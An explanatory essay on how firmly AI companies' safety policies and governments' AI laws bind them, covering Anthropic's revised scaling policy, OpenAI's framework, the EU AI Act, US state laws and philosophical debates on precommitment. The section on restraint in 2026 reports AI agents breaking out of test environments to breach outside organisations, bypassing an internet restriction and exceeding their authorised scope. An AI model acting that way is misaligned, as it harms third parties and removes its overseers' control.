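In November 2023, when the British government was urging AI developers to adopt safety policies, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the company rewrote it, still described a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

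Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its level 3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay the model only while that lead lasts. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will match them. "Highly capable" currently means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

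In return, Anthropic now requires itself to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that add significant risk. It must also keep a public list of safety goals and report whether it meets them, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, and Anthropic cited a RAND finding that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible". It also argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Citigroup's Charles Prince made a similar argument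 in 2007, though Anthropic says the public would also lose if it stopped.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added another reason, which was the enormous pressure he felt to judge that models had not crossed the higher thresholds. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop, with little visible benefit to anyone if its rivals carried on. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

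Suppose that wrongly judging a model safe would cost a company 300 and adding the required safeguards would cost 30. The company does best to add them once it sees more than a 30/300, or 10 percent, chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the requirement is instead a long pause costing 240, it does best to wait until the chance exceeds 80 percent. When the chance is between 10 and 80 percent, the company will report a different result from the same evidence depending on the requirement. Making a tripwire's penalty heavier can therefore make the result less reliable when the company does its own assessment.

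Anthropic was near this position two weeks before the rewrite. One threshold in its policy was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that the judgement was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic dropped that threshold and kept only the much higher one.

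### What the critics say

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises that other people relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent figure in online debates about AI safety, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. One senior employee had publicly scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. The critics say Anthropic gained staff and goodwill from the impression that the policy was binding and did little to correct it.

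Anthropic can reply that its policy always allowed revisions and that previous versions had an escape clause. But neither critic wanted the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka thinks Anthropic should never have published the old policy and was right to abandon it, but should still answer for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for admitting the change before a dangerous model forced a decision.

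In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund write that they disliked the rewritten policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought a pause likely. They feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports, and they noted that Anthropic still mostly evaluates itself. They also suggested easy promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

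OpenAI had already made its framework more conditional in April 2025 by adding a clause that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

| | Earlier text | Later text |
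|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, if its safeguards are not ready | 2023: pause training or delay release | 2026: delay only with a clear lead, or to match rivals who have all contained the risk |
| Anthropic, if a rival is careless | 2023: loosen only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments. 2024: may lower safeguards if a rival passes or is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones | 2026: no promise of stronger future safeguards unless rivals adopt them or Anthropic leads |
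| OpenAI, if its safeguards are not ready | 2023: release only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower; develop further only if it is "high" or lower | 2025: "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release; "Critical" capability also needs them during development |
| OpenAI, if a rival is careless | 2023: no such clause | 2025: may adjust its requirements, with public notice |

In the 2023 version of its policy, Anthropic explicitly ruled out justifying a dangerous model by pointing to other companies' dangerous models. Since 2024 it has allowed that justification in some form. In 2026 it also changed which rule applies when nobody is sure what rivals are doing, which will be most of the time. Under the 2024 text, the strict rule applied until Anthropic could show that a rival was careless. Under the 2026 text, the looser rule applies until Anthropic has strong evidence that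 its rivals are careful or that it is well ahead of them. An expiry date on a limit similarly shifts the burden of proof to those who want to keep the limit.

### The White House promises

Companies have also made promises to governments, which are harder to check than the companies' own frameworks. In 2023 fifteen companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including testing by outsiders, reporting on their models' limits and protecting unreleased weights. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

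The 16 companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17 percent. The three indicators covered cybersecurity, programmes to detect insider threats, and limits on who can reach the weights. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all the points, and the other 11 companies got none.

A zero means the company published no adequate evidence, not that it left its weights unprotected. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, and a careful company might keep them secret. Some of the eleven mostly don't develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this and blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and had no mechanism for monitoring. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since the leading developers already had commercial reasons to guard their weights. The result still reflects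 poorly on voluntary commitments, because after more than a year the public could not tell whether most signatories had kept this commitment.

### Restraint in 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In August OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

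At about the same time, OpenAI had to judge whether a model had crossed one of its written thresholds. Its framework reserves the "Critical" level in cybersecurity for models that can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach this level, and that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The general version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities.

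The Critical threshold therefore changed how OpenAI handled and released Astra but did not stop it. This is by design, since the 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards and lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient. The 2023 wording might not have stopped Astra either, since it applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside service on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI shut down that run, then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that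 OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

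Incidents prompted most of these decisions, except the August controls on Astra, which followed from the written threshold, and the shelved release, which followed from test results. OpenAI's capability levels measure what a model can do, so they would not by themselves identify a model that exceeds its instructions. The influence of outside attention is harder to separate from that of the incidents that attracted it. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and by late September a senator and the Federal Trade Commission were both investigating, so OpenAI had plenty of reason to look careful.

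Anthropic paused six months after dropping its promise to pause, so a company evidently can stop without having promised to. Anthropic had said in April that it remained free to pause. These stoppages also cost much less than the open-ended one implied by the old promise would have. The shelved release probably cost OpenAI more, since Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 that same month. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because a model that ignores its limits is a bad product and a legal risk.

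In each case, the company that had stopped also decided when it was safe to start again. OpenAI, for example, needed nobody's permission to restart its largest training run.

### Who could hold a company to its word?

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. An embedded evaluator could see unreleased models and internal records, and might notice trouble months before it appeared in a published report. American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks for the same reason.

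Access alone does not make an evaluator independent, because the company can normally end the arrangement and may control what the evaluator publishes. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports partly address this. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, should not depend on AI companies for all their income, and may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. But version 3.0 required such a review only for a highly capable model whose public report was significantly redacted. Outsiders with access can still report unwelcome facts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its own findings on the Hugging Face attack in August, including how many of OpenAI's agents had taken part. Somebody must also act on what evaluators find, as Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings show.

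Anthropic's own check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and can elect a majority of its board. The board must consult the trust before changing the safety policy but does not need its consent, so the trust had no formal veto over the removal of the pause. But if Anthropic wants to proceed with a risky model largely because rivals' models are risky too, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request outside reviews and has had to approve the reviewers. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

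OpenAI began as a non-profit, and a non-profit foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company could not have survived the loss of its staff, many of whom held stakes that would have lost much of their value.

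When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its foundation received about 26 percent of the company. The foundation can order OpenAI to stop, but it would lose a great deal of money by doing so, because that stake is most of its wealth.

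## How firmly do governments' AI rules bind them, and what could bind them more?

A president may lose nothing by dropping a predecessor's AI policy, whereas a company that drops a safety promise at least risks its reputation with staff and customers.

### Orders and promises

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. It also gave federal agencies tasks of their own, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported more than 200 AI hires by July 2024. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back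 in office.

The Commerce Department's institute for testing models survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By May 2026 it was signing voluntary testing agreements with developers, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Trump administration's own worries about AI and cyberattacks probably did more to save the institute than anything in Biden's order.

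The White House has since preferred agreements with companies. In August 2026 officials met the largest developers to discuss rules for the most capable models, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy at not seeing the rules. A government loses little by dropping a private rule, because few people can tell that it has done so.

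The White House accord of 29 September is public and, according to Trump, morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and sets no standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

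On 3 December the US government and the companies added deadlines to their AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then. Deadlines make a breach easier to spot, but someone still has to object to it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead their customers, though the president can now dismiss its members at will.

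### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much harder to undo. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can formally propose an amendment. A majority in the European Parliament must then approve it, and so must 55 percent of member governments, together representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

The act took effect in stages. Its bans on certain uses of AI began in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began that August. Rules for "high-risk" systems, which help make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and border control, were due in August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later.

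In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies asked for a two-year pause on the parts of the EU's AI Act that had not yet taken effect. Their complaint was reasonable, because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late. The Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under its proposal, the high-risk rules would begin once the Commission found that the standards were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and the governments kept only fixed dates, which left the Commission less room to decide when the rules began. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

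A phase-in date gives firms a reason to wait if they think it might move. Suppose preparing on time costs a firm €2 million, which is wasted if the date moves, and being unready costs it €5 million if the date holds. The firm prepares only if it thinks the date has more than a 40 percent chance of holding. If most firms then wait, their unreadiness becomes an argument for moving the date, much as the houses on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain became an argument for levees. Firms that have seen one postponement may well expect another before December 2027.

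The sixteen-month postponement will also have a lasting effect. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin are largely exempt until someone significantly redesigns them, so the delay will leave more systems exempt.

The rules already in force fared better. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendment, reports that the amendment rolled back none of them and added two bans, on AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material. The rules in force may have survived as much because they faced less opposition as because they had already started. The duties for general-purpose models fall on a few companies, many of them American, whereas the high-risk rules would have affected a great many European firms.

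The act also provides for its own revision. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. It can alter the high-risk list on its own, within limits, unless Parliament or the governments object. It can also change the threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, above which a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk and needs extra testing. These powers, which the Commission can use to loosen the act as well as tighten it, last five years and renew automatically unless Parliament or the governments oppose renewal.

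Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the July amendment widened the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a dangerous model. But the Commission also promotes European AI and proposed the postponement, so its position resembles that of the old US Atomic Energy Commission. After four months there is little evidence of how it will use these powers against a large developer.

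### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety policy, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company may weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law punishes companies for breaking their current policies but does little to stop them from weakening those policies. From 2027, a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether the law's definitions need updating.

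SB 813, another Californian bill introduced in 2025, offers a reward instead. Private bodies licensed by the state would certify a developer's safety practices, and certification would help the developer in court if somebody sued over harm its model had caused. Developers would then have a reason to defend the scheme, as DuPont did with the ozone treaty. But the certifiers would have a reason to please the developers, who are their customers. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before 2008, and they gave top grades to bad mortgage securities.

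New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths, which was the closest any of these state laws came to a tripwire that would stop a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the bar, brought the rest closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. The amendments also created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

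Illinois's SB 315 goes further than SB 53 by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, although companies have until then to ask for a delay.

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it before its duties applied to anyone. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices to the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original act, but no court had ruled. Polis had voiced doubts about that act when he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

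Colorado, New York and the EU all weakened or postponed duties between passing them and applying them. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, which left opponents little time to weaken or delay it, but it was mild enough for Anthropic to endorse it.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A later attempt to attach a ban to another bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*. Some of the resistance has come from Republicans. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as instrumental in defeating the 2025 ban, and Texas has an AI law that passed with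 bipartisan support.

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. In March 2026 a White House plan asked Congress to go further, saying states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. None of these steps repealed a state law, and a later president could reverse Trump's order as easily as he reversed Biden's AI order.

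In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required the largest AI developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audits and the freeze on state laws would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

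If one act both required audits and protected companies from state AI laws, its expiry date would give both sides a reason to seek renewal. Companies would lose their protection if the act lapsed, and supporters of audits would lose the requirement. Each side could still hold out for renewing only the half it liked. Companies would be in the stronger position if most states had stopped writing AI laws in the meantime, because a lapse would then expose them to fewer state laws.

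Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to its three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national standard, saying that some states require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data needed to do it.

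In November Trahan proposed that the federal act set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte has not agreed to the change. The state laws are safer for now mainly because Democrats won, and another election could put them back at risk.

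| Rule | Expiry | Review body | Tripwire | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | None | Federal agencies | Training above 10²⁶ operations: report to the government | A president's signature; revoked in January 2025 |
| White House accord, 2026 | None | Auditors chosen by each company | None | A company's own decision |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | None; Commission's updating powers renew every five years by default | AI Office, with an expert panel | Training above 10²⁵ operations: extra duties | Commission proposal, then Parliament and a weighted majority of governments |
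| California, SB 53 | None | State department, on definitions only | Training above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million: publish a safety policy | Ordinary statute or federal override |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | Office in the financial regulator | Much as in California | Ordinary statute or federal override |
| Illinois, SB 315 | None | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 | None that stops a model | Ordinary statute or federal override |
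| Colorado, 2024 act | None | Attorney general | None | Replaced by ordinary statute in May 2026 |
| House draft, June 2026 (not law) | Three years, for audits and state freeze alike | Licensed auditors, every six months | Size of model and company: audits | Lapses unless Congress renews it |

### Committing a superpower to restraint

All the laws in the table rely on institutions that the lawmakers can change. Two research proposals try to get around this. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States is about to develop AI far ahead of everyone else's. A rival might attack first if it expected the United States to use that AI to destroy the rival's independence, so the United States would be safer if it could convince rivals that it would never do so.

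The paper's basic condition is that an American promise is believable only if m, what an aggressive government would lose by breaking it, is at least as large as V, what that government would gain by exploiting its lead. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to a rival, and a dominant country may not care what others think of it. Spending money up front to show good faith doesn't help. A government that has already spent 20 gets V − 20 if it breaks the promise and −20 if it keeps it, so breaking the promise still gains it V.

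Two features of powerful AI make the condition harder to meet. V could become enormous, and a sum that looks huge today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Intentions can also change. A new president may want different things, and a restrained one may change his mind once he has the power.

Some of the paper's measures would fit within existing law. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and could narrow the exceptions that let him delay notifying it of covert action. The consultation requirement would need to cover short strikes, because an earlier bill applied only to combat expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might end sooner. Developers could also train models to respect other countries' sovereignty, but nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably.

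The stronger measures are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Or it could connect important data centres to a switch that cuts their power if sensors detect an American first strike.

Patell and Guest compare the last idea to the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The clause prevented Russia and China from blocking the sanctions with a veto, but it could not make them enforce the sanctions, which they refused to recognise.

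Patell and Guest don't claim that restraint is the best strategy, and they say the strongest measures go far beyond what Washington would consider today. They think it would be hard to reassure a rival that was sure the Americans would gain such power and abuse it. A rival that doubted either point would need less reassurance, and perhaps only until it caught up.

The main objection is that no government would accept in advance a penalty large enough to restrain it if it became all-powerful, and a rival has little reason to trust a smaller one. A country that could overwhelm its rivals might also take its chips back by force. The paper's partial answer is that the country would have to strike the host and the rival at the same moment.

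### Chips that keep a promise

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building enforcement into the hardware. A sealed case would hold the AI chip and a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone tampered with the case, the device would erase its secret keys and perhaps disable the chip. The second processor could sign statements about what the chip had done without revealing the details, and it could block forbidden work.

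An owner could then commit its chips to a rule for a fixed period, for example by ruling out training runs above 10²⁶ operations for two years. It could not cancel the rule early, and outsiders could use the chips to verify that the rule was in place. Two rivals could each promise to renew some months before the period ended, so that a missed renewal would give warning, as notice periods do in treaties. They could take turns committing a portion of their chips, so neither would have to commit all of its own first.

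Such chips could also help to prove that no secret run of 10²⁶ operations had taken place. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days of continuous work to reach that total. If signed records accounted for 95 percent of their capacity, a secret run on the remainder would take more than six years.

Petrie and colleagues also sketch when states would keep to such an agreement. They assume that rivals would detect cheating soon enough to limit the cheater's chance of winning a race to 75 percent, that the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, roughly the same as keeping the agreement, which is worth 1. A state that valued winning at three times the agreement would cheat.

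The technology could take years to develop, and the cases would have to withstand attacks by governments. The chips can't detect whether someone is looking for a software flaw to fix it or to exploit it. A developer might get around a size limit by training several smaller models that work together. Whoever sets the rules could also abuse them, so Petrie and colleagues suggest that several major states should have to approve each one. A mistake in a rule that nobody can cancel would last until the period ended, which is a reason to keep the periods short.

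The most serious objection is that a state that can manufacture chips can make new ones without the rule. The paper concedes that even the strictest version could not bind such a state permanently. The commitment would last roughly as long as the state took to build a large enough stock of ordinary chips, and rivals would have to watch its factories to know that it had started.

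## When is it wrong to bind those who come later?

A chip that enforces a two-year rule mostly binds the people who accepted the rule. But Austria's constitutional ban on fission plants already binds voters who were children, or not yet born, when parliament passed it in 1999. If most of them came to want reactors, just over a third of the legislators could still block a repeal.

### Jefferson and Madison

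Thomas Jefferson objected to binding later generations in a letter written from Paris in September 1789 and published as *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*. He started from the claim that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living." Usufruct is the right to use property and keep what it yields without using it up. Jefferson imagined that two French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took all the rent in France. He argued that their subjects' descendants would not have to hand over the country, because their right to the land came from nature, not from the kings.

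Jefferson then calculated how long a generation could bind itself. From a French table of deaths, he worked out that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he argued, most of those who had agreed to a law would be dead, and enforcing it was "an act of force, and not of right." With today's longer lives, the same calculation would give more than thirty years.

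Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations can repeal laws they dislike. He replied that repeal is difficult in practice because factions capture legislatures, bribery corrupts them and every proposal meets obstacles. He concluded that a law that expires is easier to manage than one that needs a repeal.

Madison replied with strong objections in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790). The living inherit improvements as well as burdens, so they can fairly owe something in return. A debt taken on to repel an invader also benefits people not yet born. If every law lapsed after 19 years, property rights would lapse too, and they would lose value as the date approached. The obstacles that keep a legislature from passing oppressive laws would also keep it from renewing good ones, a problem that American laws with expiry dates have since run into.

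Madison's alternative was tacit consent, under which people who don't object to a law accept it. He added that majority rule itself depends on tacit consent, since nobody born into a society ever agreed to be outvoted. But silence is evidence of consent only if objectors could have won. If 60 percent of a parliament votes to lift a ban but lifting it takes two-thirds, the ban's survival doesn't show that the country consents. Madison's argument is therefore stronger for ordinary laws with no expiry date than for laws that a simple majority can't repeal.

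Though Jefferson did not say so in the letter, his premise that the living may use the earth but not use it up also implies that releasing an engineered virus wrongs later generations more seriously than leaving them an inconvenient law.

### Waldron against the ropes

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known modern case against constitutional self-binding, including in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out Waldron's objections, then tries to answer them. Waldron argues that a later majority that wants to lift a limit usually just disagrees with the earlier one, whereas Ulysses under the Sirens' spell had lost his reason, and that the earlier majority has no better claim to be the community's true self.

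Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions, whereas judges who enforce a constitution have to interpret phrases that people reasonably read differently. If the worry is that a majority will act in a passing panic, Waldron thinks a delay would deal with it and leave the majority in charge.

These objections rest on the view that giving each vote equal weight is a way of respecting persons, a claim of Waldron's that Eisgruber (2002) quotes in *Democracy and Disagreement*. Under a two-thirds rule, one vote to keep a limit cancels two votes to lift it. Adopting the rule by majority vote doesn't make it democratic, in Waldron's view, because people can vote for undemocratic things. In *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, González-Ricoy (2013) tries to defend self-binding against this objection by working out what else would make a constitutional right democratic.

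Waldron (2006) adds that old wording distorts later argument. Judges argue about what a text means and what earlier courts made of it, and give only a few paragraphs to the question that matters. He contrasts the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion ruling with the House of Commons debate of 1966, in which members discussed the moral and practical issues themselves for about a hundred printed pages. Limits on technology can avoid some of this distortion if they leave little to interpret, as Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research does, but such limits are also harder to correct.

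### Holmes on rules that make choice possible

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how government by consent can coexist with a founding agreement that is deliberately hard to change. According to Kis, Holmes answers that a crowd cannot decide anything until it has settled how it decides. If the voting rules were open to challenge at every vote, no vote would settle anything. Fixing the rules therefore lets later generations make collective decisions they otherwise could not.

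Waldron replies that this is only choosing a procedure in advance, whereas real self-binding rules out particular decisions, as the ropes ruled out swimming to the Sirens. Kis thinks the line is less sharp, because some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions. He argues that calm people who merely disagree could choose such a procedure, knowing that it will sometimes keep them from getting what they want. He also points out that Waldron's objections would count against elected parliaments, whose members are a tiny part of the population and use their own judgement, though Waldron does not want to abolish parliaments.

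Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example suggests another answer to Waldron. The government that builds the levees is thinking clearly, yet it would have been better off if it had been bound not to build them, because then nobody would have built houses on the flood plain. *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* makes the same point about borrowing, since a government that can commit itself to repay gets loans at lower interest than one that can't. Successors may resent having to honour such a commitment and still have gained from it overall.

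Holmes's argument supports protecting elections, free speech and probably a safety reviewer's right to publish, since voters need these to judge anything. It does little to justify a ban on reactors, because a country can govern itself without such a ban. But it would support limiting a technology that could end self-government, for example by letting a small group seize power permanently.

### Elster changes his mind

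By the time he published *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Jon Elster had reasons beyond the lack of an outside enforcer to doubt the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses's ropes. In a related essay, *Ulises revisitado*, he calls this change self-criticism. He credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks Seip's claim is too strong but closer to the truth than his own earlier view.

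Elster's example is the French constitution of 1791, which barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature asked for them. Louis XVI had massed soldiers around the assembly two years earlier, and the members were binding him rather than themselves. Elster also imagines a constitutional assembly in which 51 percent favour strong property rights but expect to lose their majority, so they write those rights into the constitution and require 67 percent to remove them. This is the lame-duck problem that critics of legislative entrenchment worry about.

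Elster still finds real cases of self-binding, such as Hungary's legislators, who in 1989 and 1990 created a constitutional court able to strike down their own laws. A rule can have good effects whatever its makers wanted, so their motive does not settle whether it should stand. Rothwell (2025), in *Ulysses Rebound*, goes further and argues that both sides of the debate wrongly assume that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If she is right, Elster's discovery matters less than it seems. But people bound by others still need a reason to accept the limit, and that reason has to be that the limit is good for them, which is hard to know when it is new.

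### When the limit itself is the mistake

Romano's complaint that legislatures write financial laws when they know least applies to new technologies too, and a strong lock can preserve the resulting mistakes. For example, it would have preserved the strict 1976 guidelines on DNA research.

Germany's nuclear phase-out is the best-studied case of the harm a mistaken limit might do. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha trained a statistical model on hourly records of how power plants ran under different conditions, then used it to predict how the same plants would have run if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

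Their 2019 working paper estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year. More than 70 percent of that came from about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, mostly from burning coal. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

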